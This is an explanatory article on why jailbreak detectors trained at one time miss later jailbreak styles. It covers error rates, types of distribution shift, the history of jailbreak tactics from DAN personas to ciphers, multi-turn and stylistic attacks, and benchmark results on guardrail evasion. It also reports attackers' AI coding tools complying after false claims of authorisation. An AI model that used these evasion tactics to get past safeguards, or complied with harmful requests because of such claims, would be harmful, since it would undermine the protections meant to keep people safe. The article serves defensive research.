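# Distribution shift in jailbreak detectors: why classifiers trained at one time miss later jailbreak styles

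## What a jailbreak detector does and what it means for its inputs to shift

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a large language model for attempts to defeat the model's safety training. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and a jailbreak is an input written to make the model answer such a request anyway. The detector, which many developers call a guardrail, is separate from the model and labels each prompt or response as jailbreak or benign. It learns to do this from examples collected before a certain date. After that date, attackers keep changing their wording, and ordinary users change what they ask about. Researchers call the difference between training inputs and live inputs distribution shift, or drift when it builds up over time. A frozen detector is one that its operator trains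 once and never updates.

A jailbreak prompt has two parts, which Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call the exploit and the payload in *JailbreaksOverTime*. The exploit is the text meant to defeat the safety training, and the payload is the harmful request. Some exploits, called universal jailbreaks, work with many different payloads, so people can post them on a forum for others to use with their own requests. A single-purpose jailbreak is written around one request, so it can't be reused for a different one. Piet and colleagues study only universal jailbreaks because these are easier to reuse and, they believe, make up most of what attackers have used so far. Their sorting of one forum-based collection gives some reason to doubt that universal jailbreaks are the majority. Of 2,674 prompts, they kept 938 as universal jailbreaks and discarded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play.

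Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "universal" in a stricter sense. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for an approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed answers. They are concerned with non-experts who need help with every step of a long technical process and cannot check whether the answers are right. A reusable exploit that works only occasionally, or yields only vague answers, would meet Piet and colleagues' definition but not this one.

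### Kinds of detector

The simplest place for a detector is in front of the model, where a prompt classifier reads the user's text and can block it before the model responds. But the classifier has to judge an attempt without knowing whether it would have worked. A response classifier reads the model's output, which is better evidence of harm but weaker evidence of a jailbreak, since models sometimes answer harmful requests that use no exploit. Waiting for the full response would also prevent users from seeing the text as it is generated, as they expect to, so Sharma and colleagues trained their response classifier to estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete response will be harmful. Generation stops when the estimate crosses a set threshold.

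Some responses look harmless without the prompt that produced them, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the response together with its prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the replacement. That is about half the rate, but the estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

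A probe uses no text. While a language model processes an input it computes, for each token and at each of its layers, a long list of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's account of its own probes, give the most basic version. It multiplies the activation vector x_j of each token by a learned weight vector w and averages over the n tokens of the input:

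f = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j

A constant and a squashing function then turn f into a score between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The drawback is that a probe works with only one model, because its weights refer to that model's activations. A new model needs a new probe, and outsiders cannot build one without access to the model's internals.

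Operators can combine probes with text classifiers. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for production, a probe scores every exchange and passes about one in eighteen to a larger text classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It can tolerate more false positives from the probe because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

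All of these detectors can be updated faster than a language model's safety training. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. They retrain their own detector, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, every week. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) updated a prompt classifier using one example of each of several attack strategies, with a language model writing many variants of each example for training. Companies now update the detectors on live products too. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added a new classifier and accepted that more harmless coding and debugging requests would trigger it.

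### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every detector involves that last trade-off. The detector outputs a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but blocks more innocent users. Anthropic describes the choice as a "safety margin" around the requests it actually wants to stop. A wider margin gives more assurance that nothing harmful gets through but causes more false alarms.

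The true positive rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, and the true negative rate is the share it lets through. Lowering the threshold can raise the true positive rate, so that rate means little without the false positive rate. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first. They score a large set of benign prompts, set the threshold so that, say, 0.1% of them score above it, and then count how many jailbreaks do.

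Setting a threshold for a target this low requires a lot of benign data. The benchmark of Piet and colleagues has 19,650 benign prompts, so at 0.1% the threshold depends on the twenty or so that score highest. The data also need to resemble the real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their older pair of classifiers and its replacement to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Both rates were below the target, but the calibration did not guarantee that they would be.

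The reason for aiming so low is that jailbreaks are rare. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A false positive rate of 0.1% applies to the other 999,000 and produces 999 false alarms. If the detector misses 0.2% of the jailbreaks it catches 998, and so about half of all its alarms are false. In general, where π is the share of jailbreaks in the traffic, FPR the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate,

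false share of alarms = (1 − π)·FPR / [(1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR]

Because π is so small, the share of alarms that are false depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, which would look excellent in many other uses of machine learning, the same service would raise 9,990 false alarms a day, ten for every jailbreak it caught.

A rate of one jailbreak in a thousand prompts seems to be a reasonable order of magnitude, though other services may differ a good deal. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, or about one in 365. They looked only at prompts that had drawn a toxic response from a test model, so the true number is probably higher.

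Operators behave as if false alarms are the errors they most need to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first Constitutional Classifiers were hard to deploy partly because they refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. But a false alarm on a benign question that closely resembles an attack, such as a student's question about a famous security breach, counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

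Suppose the detector's false negative rate rises from 0.2% to 5.5%, as Piet and colleagues measured for a frozen detector over nine months. The detector still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks, but the number it misses each day rises from 2 to 55. The operator would have trouble noticing, because false alarms stay at 999 and total alarms fall only from 1,997 to 1,944, a drop of under 3% that a day with slightly less traffic could explain. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calls this kind of failure silent because, without correct labels supplied in real time, a classifier in production gives no error signal as its accuracy falls.

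### What can change: p(x), p(y) and p(y|x)

A jailbreak detector receives an input x, whose correct label y is either jailbreak or benign. The inputs and their labels follow a joint probability distribution p(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in that distribution between training and use. The joint distribution can be factored as p(y|x)·p(x) or as p(x|y)·p(y), and the standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

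In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, so the inputs look different but a given input would still get the same label. New jailbreak wording is the obvious example. A style that hardly existed in the training period becomes common, but a careful human reader would have called it a jailbreak at either date. A change in what benign users ask is also covariate shift. A change in length alone can be enough to make a detector miss attacks. The averaging probe described above, which Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long inputs. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from the few that matter, and the same team's redesigned probes largely fix the problem. In a milder variant, no new styles appear and only the frequencies of the known ones change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural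 Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distributional shift, lists this separately as sub-population shift, a change in the weights of a mixture whose components stay the same.

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed, as when more people attack with the same kinds of prompt as before. Both error rates stay the same because each is a rate within one class, but the number of missed jailbreaks changes. If the service above received 2,000 jailbreaks a day instead of 1,000, the fresh detector would miss 4 instead of 2, and the share of its alarms that are false would fall to a third. The detector is no worse, although its best threshold may have changed. Operators can rarely tell from live traffic which of the two shifts is happening. Leong's monitor, which compares recent detector scores with older ones, responds to changes in both wording and the mix of harmful and benign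 prompts.

Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct label. For example, if a company revises its content policy to restrict a category of chemistry questions that it used to allow, prompts in that category immediately change from benign to violating. Moving a cut-off has the same effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a continuous quantity whose threshold for counting as positive goes up or down.

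Policy changes of this sort are routine. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes launching new models under stricter policies and adjusting them as the company learns more about the risks. In the same announcement, OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier is trained only on examples that people labelled under the policy, not on the policy itself, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. Sharma and colleagues speed up this process by generating the training examples from a written list of rules, which can be edited to produce new data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as part of their input, so a developer can revise it without retraining. But they are slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform them.

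The same change can count as more than one type of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie covariate shift to problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift to problems in which the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Jailbreaks fit both descriptions. A reviewer who applies a policy to a text goes from input to label, so new wording is covariate shift. An attacker decides to attack and then writes the text, so new wording is a change in p(x|y), which Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify as concept shift if the share of attacks stays the same. Piet and colleagues take the reviewer's view and assume that p(x) and p(y) may change but p(y|x) does not, because the label of a given prompt will not change over time.

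That assumption is sound when x is the full text and the policy doesn't change, but it can fail when the detector has less information. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a paper on malware classifiers, describes a new malware family that is indistinguishable from harmless software in the features the classifier uses. The definition of malware hasn't changed, but some inputs with those features are now malicious, so p(y|x) has changed when x is only those features. A response classifier that doesn't see the prompt can have the same problem, because whether an innocent-looking response is harmful can depend on the prompt.

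Security researchers mostly use "concept drift" for all of these types of shift. *ADAPT* (2025), another malware paper, does so explicitly. Barbero and colleagues do too, because in practice it is extremely hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each type. Piet and colleagues also use the term, a few lines after assuming that p(y|x) stays fixed, although concept drift strictly means a change in p(y|x).

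## How jailbreak styles change over time

Most new jailbreak styles come out of a repeating cycle. Someone finds an exploit and shares it, other users copy and adapt it, the model's developer trains against it, and users look for another. Piet and colleagues call the early part of this cycle discovery and diffusion, and they imitate it in their benchmark by sampling jailbreaks according to users' votes on a sharing site. Detector operators are at a disadvantage because they usually get training examples only after an exploit has started to spread.

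### The cycle in its first year

The most detailed record of the cycle is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts dated December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues later reused the collection, found the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, adapting them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

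Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 clusters, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The durations measure how long people kept posting variants, which may differ from how long the exploit worked.

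The earliest and most widespread cluster grew out of "DAN", short for "do anything now", a persona that supposedly has no rules. The cluster's first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, variants reached other forums about a month later, and the last prompt dates from October 2023. Shen and colleagues suspect that patches by OpenAI and other developers ended it. By then users had built longer prompts that combined the persona with other tactics. Prompts in the main cluster of this kind averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the DAN cluster.

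Jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, and they got longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT models with stronger security. Users seem to have added text to get past each new defence. The extra text may not have helped much, since Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between prompt length and success rate.

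People also changed where they shared jailbreaks. Most appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September over three quarters appeared on websites that collect prompts. Jailbreaks typically reached these websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One cluster that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, where developers might notice. A defender who gathered training data only from Reddit would have missed this cluster for almost five months.

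Shen and colleagues examined OpenAI's response to these jailbreaks by running them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the larger clusters succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The success rate of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI seems to have acted against the jailbreaks rather than the questions. The November version refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt. It had apparently learned to recognise the wording, because lightly rewording the prompts raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of rewording.

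### Tactics in real conversations

Many jailbreaks are never posted on forums. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for them in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers kept about 16,850 prompts that came from conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter and also drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search the full set for those tactics and any others. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which fell into 5,688 clusters. Some were familiar, but others, such as presenting a harmful request as humour, were missing from earlier lists.

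The number of clusters is approximate because it depends on GPT-4's judgement and on how similar two tactics must be to count as the same. The average prompt used about six tactics, which matters more for a detector than the number of clusters. Many styles that look new are therefore likely to be new combinations of old tactics, and 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million different pairs.

### What patching does now

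Developers have kept closing off known exploits since 2023. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attack methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that, within each family, newer models were less vulnerable. The industry consortium MLCommons reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) that known kinds of attack raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the models it tested, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the same requests asked plainly. Familiar jailbreak wording may now make these models more likely to refuse, as it did with GPT-3.5 in November 2023. The attacks may instead confuse the models. In the *JailMeter* tests, some models failed to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave answers of no use to an attacker.

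Patching a model against one jailbreak prompt doesn't necessarily stop the tactic behind it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they took the underlying mechanisms, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and wrote new versions. Their 67 components can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

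A single developer's progress against jailbreaks can be uneven. When experts chose the combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A tactic that fails on one model or topic can still work on another, so people have a reason to keep using it.

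### The succession of styles

New kinds of jailbreak have appeared in roughly the order below. The dates are those of early posts or papers, and some users probably tried the same ideas sooner.

Attempts to override a model's instructions are older than ChatGPT. The earliest of the 32 attack papers listed in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) covers such attempts and dates from 17 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Persona and role-play jailbreaks followed, including DAN, which spread in January and February 2023.

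Machine-optimised text also dates from 2023. A program repeatedly adjusts a string of text until the model complies, and the best-known method requires access to the model's internals. The result is often gibberish. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured a perplexity of over 4,000 for machine-optimised attacks on one target model, compared with about 9 for attacks that a language model had written in ordinary sentences.

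Two of the listed papers from September 2023 described ways to generate jailbreak prompts automatically, and two from October covered requests in languages other than English, including languages with little training data. Papers on visually disguised or scrambled text came out in February and October 2024. *WildTeaming at Scale* (June 2024) used language models to write new attacks from collected tactics. Adaptive methods, which revise an attack based on the model's response, have since become more important. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive and persuasive attacks accounted for over 90% of successes against both models, while fixed disguises almost never worked.

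Researchers began studying long-context and multi-turn attacks in 2024. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) cites work from that year on prompts filled with many examples of a model complying, and a 2024 collection of jailbreaks that people carried out over several messages. Its own dataset contains 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian model, with an average of about three adversarial messages per conversation. Each message in a multi-turn attack can look harmless, so a detector that scores messages one at a time may miss the intent.

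The most recent kind of jailbreak is stylistic rewriting, which keeps the meaning of a harmful request but changes its genre or register. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) mentions research from 2026 on instructions disguised as poems. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe rewriting in classical Chinese as one of the new techniques that the security company Sangfor had to train its detector to recognise.

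Sangfor's list also includes role-play, more than three years after DAN. Giarrusso and colleagues describe role-play as one of the most used approaches and the basis of several other families of prompts. So a style the public has known for years can still be new to a detector whose training data contained few examples of it, or only examples with different wording.

### What people use in practice

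Jailbreaks in ordinary use can be less inventive than lists of attack papers suggest. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations and compared about 104,000 of them on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and their complexity stayed stable over time. The researchers conclude that users and developers are not in an endless arms race.

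That conclusion needs some caution because Creo and colleagues treated a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever the user's text scored as toxic. An insult could count as an attempt, while a politely worded jailbreak would count as normal. Only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period to study change. Styles could also change without changing the level of complexity, because a poem and a persona could score about the same. The study is good evidence that ordinary users aren't writing increasingly elaborate attacks, but it doesn't measure how often they switch from one kind to another.

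The best evidence on what criminals type comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs of prompts on the machines where they run, and Talos collected logs that attackers had left behind. Most of the time, the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Many users claimed to own the system they were attacking or described the work as a security competition or bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. Some divided a task into harmless-looking parts. One saved a claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session.

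The models sometimes refused, though one objected to helping with a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had written the basic version. One user argued with a model at length, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Patching can therefore lead users to change models instead of styles, in which case the original model's detector receives fewer attacks but no new kind.

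Talos doesn't give the number of logs or the share of attempts that succeeded. Its sample also leaves out people who were careful enough to delete their logs. Most of the requests were for software work that can be legitimate, so a claim of permission, if true, would be a good reason to help. The same claim might be much less effective in a request about biological weapons.

Experts attacking stronger defences use different methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, who attack deployed safeguards to find weaknesses. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the input and output, and the rest used role-play or other techniques. The red-teamers probably needed ciphers because simpler approaches had failed. A detector trained on their attacks would probably learn little about false claims of permission, and one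 trained on the Talos logs would probably learn little about ciphers.

Criminals have less reason to invent new methods while simple ones work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of over 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts and services. They also found signs that models' safeguards were limiting harm, which seems to conflict with Talos's view that the safeguards did little. But Hughes and colleagues read discussions across a whole underground community, including people who gave up, while Talos examined the machines of people already using AI for their projects.

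Overall, new styles seem to add to the mix more often than they replace what was there. Particular texts do disappear, as the DAN cluster did, but personas and claims of authority have lasted. For a detector, the share of attacks missed is a weighted average over styles,

miss rate = Σ w_k·m_k

where w_k is the share of attacks that use style k and m_k is the share of those that the detector misses. Suppose that a frozen detector misses 0.2% of old styles and half of a new one. Its overall miss rate reaches 5.5%, the figure that Piet and colleagues measured after nine months, once the new style makes up about 11% of attacks. The other 89% can stay exactly as they were.

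### New forms and new content

Ming and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks that are new in form from harms that are new in content. A request for a known harm in classical Chinese or mathematical notation is new in form, while a plainly worded request for help with gambling is new in content if the detector was never trained to treat gambling as a violation. The six new threats they describe are split evenly between the two types. In one example, a bank finds that its detector has let gambling requests through. Nothing about such a request looks like an attack, so an operator may not notice the problem until a customer complains.

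New jailbreak forms are covariate shift as long as the policy stays the same. New content is also covariate shift if the policy already prohibited the harm but nobody had asked about it. If the prohibition is new, it is concept shift.

The distinction also affects which detectors are likely to fail. A prompt in an unfamiliar style may get past a prompt classifier, but a response classifier may still recognise the response as harmful, unless the attacker has disguised the response too, as the red-teamers did with ciphers. If the harm itself is new, both classifiers may miss it.

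Benign use changes at the same time. Piet and colleagues note that people may ask for different things as they get used to what chatbots can do. When Sangfor's system finds a cluster of unfamiliar conversations, its security team has to decide whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks in their collection were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. Claims of permission also appear in both harmful and benign prompts. The logs that Talos recovered included those of an apparently legitimate bug hunter, whose instructions listed the systems that the programme allowed people to test. As more security professionals work this way, a detector that treats claims of permission as a sign of attack will block more people who have permission.

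## Why a detector misses styles it was not trained on

A detector learns whatever separates jailbreaks from benign prompts in its training data, and the wording of the period can separate them better than the harmful request does. A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a detector checks each prompt for four features and records a 1 for each one it finds: a dangerous topic, a persona for the model to play, a statement that the usual rules no longer apply, and a claim of permission. Its training data come from early 2023. Most of the jailbreaks in them combine a persona with suspended rules, and very few benign prompts do. A dangerous topic is weaker evidence because students and journalists ask about dangerous topics too. Claims of permission are equally rare in both classes, so they get no weight. Training produces

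score = 1·topic + 2·persona + 2·rules + 0·permission

and the detector blocks any prompt that scores above 2.5.

| Prompt | Topic | Persona | Rules | Permission | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | block |
| Later jailbreak, same payload | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allow |
| Student's question about a famous security breach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
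| Request from an authorised security tester | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allow |

The payload adds 1 to the score of each jailbreak. The 2023 jailbreak gets its other 4 points from wording that the later attacker doesn't use. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since any threshold that catches the later jailbreak also blocks the student. Retraining on later examples would give the permission feature a positive weight. With a weight of 2, the later jailbreak scores 3 and the student still scores 1, but the security tester also scores 3. No choice of weights can separate the tester's prompt from the later jailbreak, because the two prompts have the same four features.

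Real detectors use far more features, but they can fail in the same way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On two collections of harmful requests not used in training, it ranged from 0% to 43%, and probes on the largest models did no better than the rest. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

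To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They had apparently learned typical phrasings and trigger words. Most of the harmful prompts were plain requests with no exploit, so the study is better evidence of what probes learn than of how many jailbreaks they miss.

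### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theory has a general result for classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any classifier h of a given type,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here S is the training distribution (the source), T is the later one (the target), and ε is the error rate on each. The divergence d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of that type, between how often the two disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

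The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. h can be wrong on the later data only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½·d more often on the later data than on the training data, by the definition of d. They can disagree on the training data only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error and disagreement rates gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on the training data and the later data.

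For a jailbreak detector, ε_S is the error the developer measures on held-out prompts from the training period. The divergence grows when attackers adopt new wording or benign users change topics, even if the change doesn't confuse the detector. λ is small if a single detector could handle both periods, and Ben-David and colleagues assume that one exists. This assumption seems reasonable for a detector that reads the full text, because a careful person could label prompts from either period. The assumption fails for the four-feature detector, which can't separate the security tester from the later jailbreak.

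Suppose a test set is half benign prompts and half jailbreaks, and the benign half stays the same while every jailbreak switches to unfamiliar wording. Then ½·d can be as high as 50%. If ε_S and λ are 1% each, the bound is 52%. A detector that let everything through would be wrong on 50% of the test set, so the bound allows for the detector missing every new jailbreak, though it doesn't predict this. A detector that had learned to recognise the payloads might miss none and still have an equally high bound, because d depends on every classifier of that type, not only the one the developer trained. An operator also can't calculate the bound in advance, because estimating d requires prompts from the later period and estimating λ requires labels for them.

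### Tests on unfamiliar attacks

The cleanest way to measure how much a detector loses is to keep the payload and change the exploit. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdaptiveGuard* with Meta's LlamaGuard-8B. They took 100 harmful requests in plain English and disguised each one in three ways. LlamaGuard blocked 72 of the plain requests, 50 of the versions wrapped in a template, 20 of the versions embedded in code and 12 of the encoded versions. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks that were absent from LlamaGuard's training data. That is probably part of the explanation, but a detector of this size may also be unable to decode the text, in which case more recent training data might not help much.

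Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of attacks on Llama 3 8B in *SoK*, their survey of jailbreak guardrails. The table shows the share of attacks that three of the prompt classifiers let through.

| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from forums | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Mutations of human-written templates | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Machine-optimised suffixes | 8% | 2% | 0% |
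| Readable prompts from a genetic algorithm | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompts refined by an attacking model | 94% | 6% | 7% |
| Requests split into parts | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Multi-turn, written in advance | 99.5% | 76% | 74% |
| Multi-turn, adaptive | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, caught every forum jailbreak and every mutated template, but missed at least 94% of the attacks in five other families. An adaptive program produced the mutated templates, so adaptation alone wasn't enough to evade Prompt Guard, probably because the mutations stayed too close to the forum prompts. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before judging it, did much better across most families but still missed most multi-turn attacks. Probes can also struggle with multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues point out that language models themselves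 handle long inputs and multi-turn conversations poorly, so a probe that depends on a model's activations might be expected to have the same difficulty.

The survey doesn't control for each detector's training data, so some of these families may simply be harder to detect than others. A high miss rate also doesn't always mean much harm. Prompt Guard let through all the Bengali requests, but Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them.

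*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that which of two attacks worked better depended on the safeguard. A genetic search got past one guard in 3% of 300 attempts. An attack driven by a language model got past it in 19%, despite trying a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Against a different safeguard, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded 75% of the time and the language-model attack 7%. The language-model attack did better against the guard because it exploited a weakness that the genetic search rarely found. Someone who had tested the guard only with the genetic search would have expected it to miss 3% of attempts.

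Different attacks also seem to work in different ways inside the protected model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes to predict which would succeed. On known methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted methods was 74% to 79% for Ministral 8B, which had no safety fine-tuning, but only 41% to 64% for the other four models, depending on the type of probe.

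These results may be worse than they look. Each test seems to have used all 300 attempts with the method left out of training, and no method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. Always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate on that model, while the probes averaged 55% to 64%. This is indirect evidence about detectors, because a probe that can't predict whether a jailbreak will succeed might still identify it as a jailbreak. The study is mainly evidence against the idea that all successful jailbreaks share one internal feature that a simple probe could find. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

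### How new were the attacks that detectors caught?

Some detectors are reported to generalise well. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) presents FrameShield, which separates a model's activations into one part for a request's goal and another for its framing, roughly the payload and the exploit. FrameShield learns what benign framings look like and flags prompts with unusual framing, so in principle it could catch a style that nobody had used before.

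To test generalisation, the researchers left some categories of goal, such as fraud or cybersecurity, out of the benign reference data. They report small losses in most cases. The version that uses each model's final layer was 58% to 82% accurate on familiar categories and 67% to 79% on new ones. A version that picks the most informative layer was 74% to 94% accurate on familiar categories but 59% to 83% on new ones. Its best result, on Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 94% to 65%.

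But a new category of goal changes only the payload, and the exploits in this test were familiar. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them as variations on one set of seed jailbreaks and was told to imitate their framings. The test therefore shows how FrameShield handles new requests in familiar wording, whereas a frozen detector usually struggles because the wording has changed. The threshold is also lenient about false positives, flagging about 5% of benign prompts, fifty times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aim for.

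AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers trained it on three families of attack at a time and tested it on the fourth. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same aim, and a detector can learn to recognise a payload that never changes. The result may not hold for general jailbreaks, whose payloads vary and sometimes look much like benign questions.

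Other good results are harder to interpret. Leong found that template-based jailbreaks got past fine-tuned safety classifiers only 1% of the time. But people have shared such templates since 2023, and the classifiers may have had similar examples in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 145 newly written prompts, on which Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only about 6 points less accurate than on public ones. This was the smallest drop among the detectors compared. It suggests that a large drop isn't inevitable, although new prompts can still use old styles.

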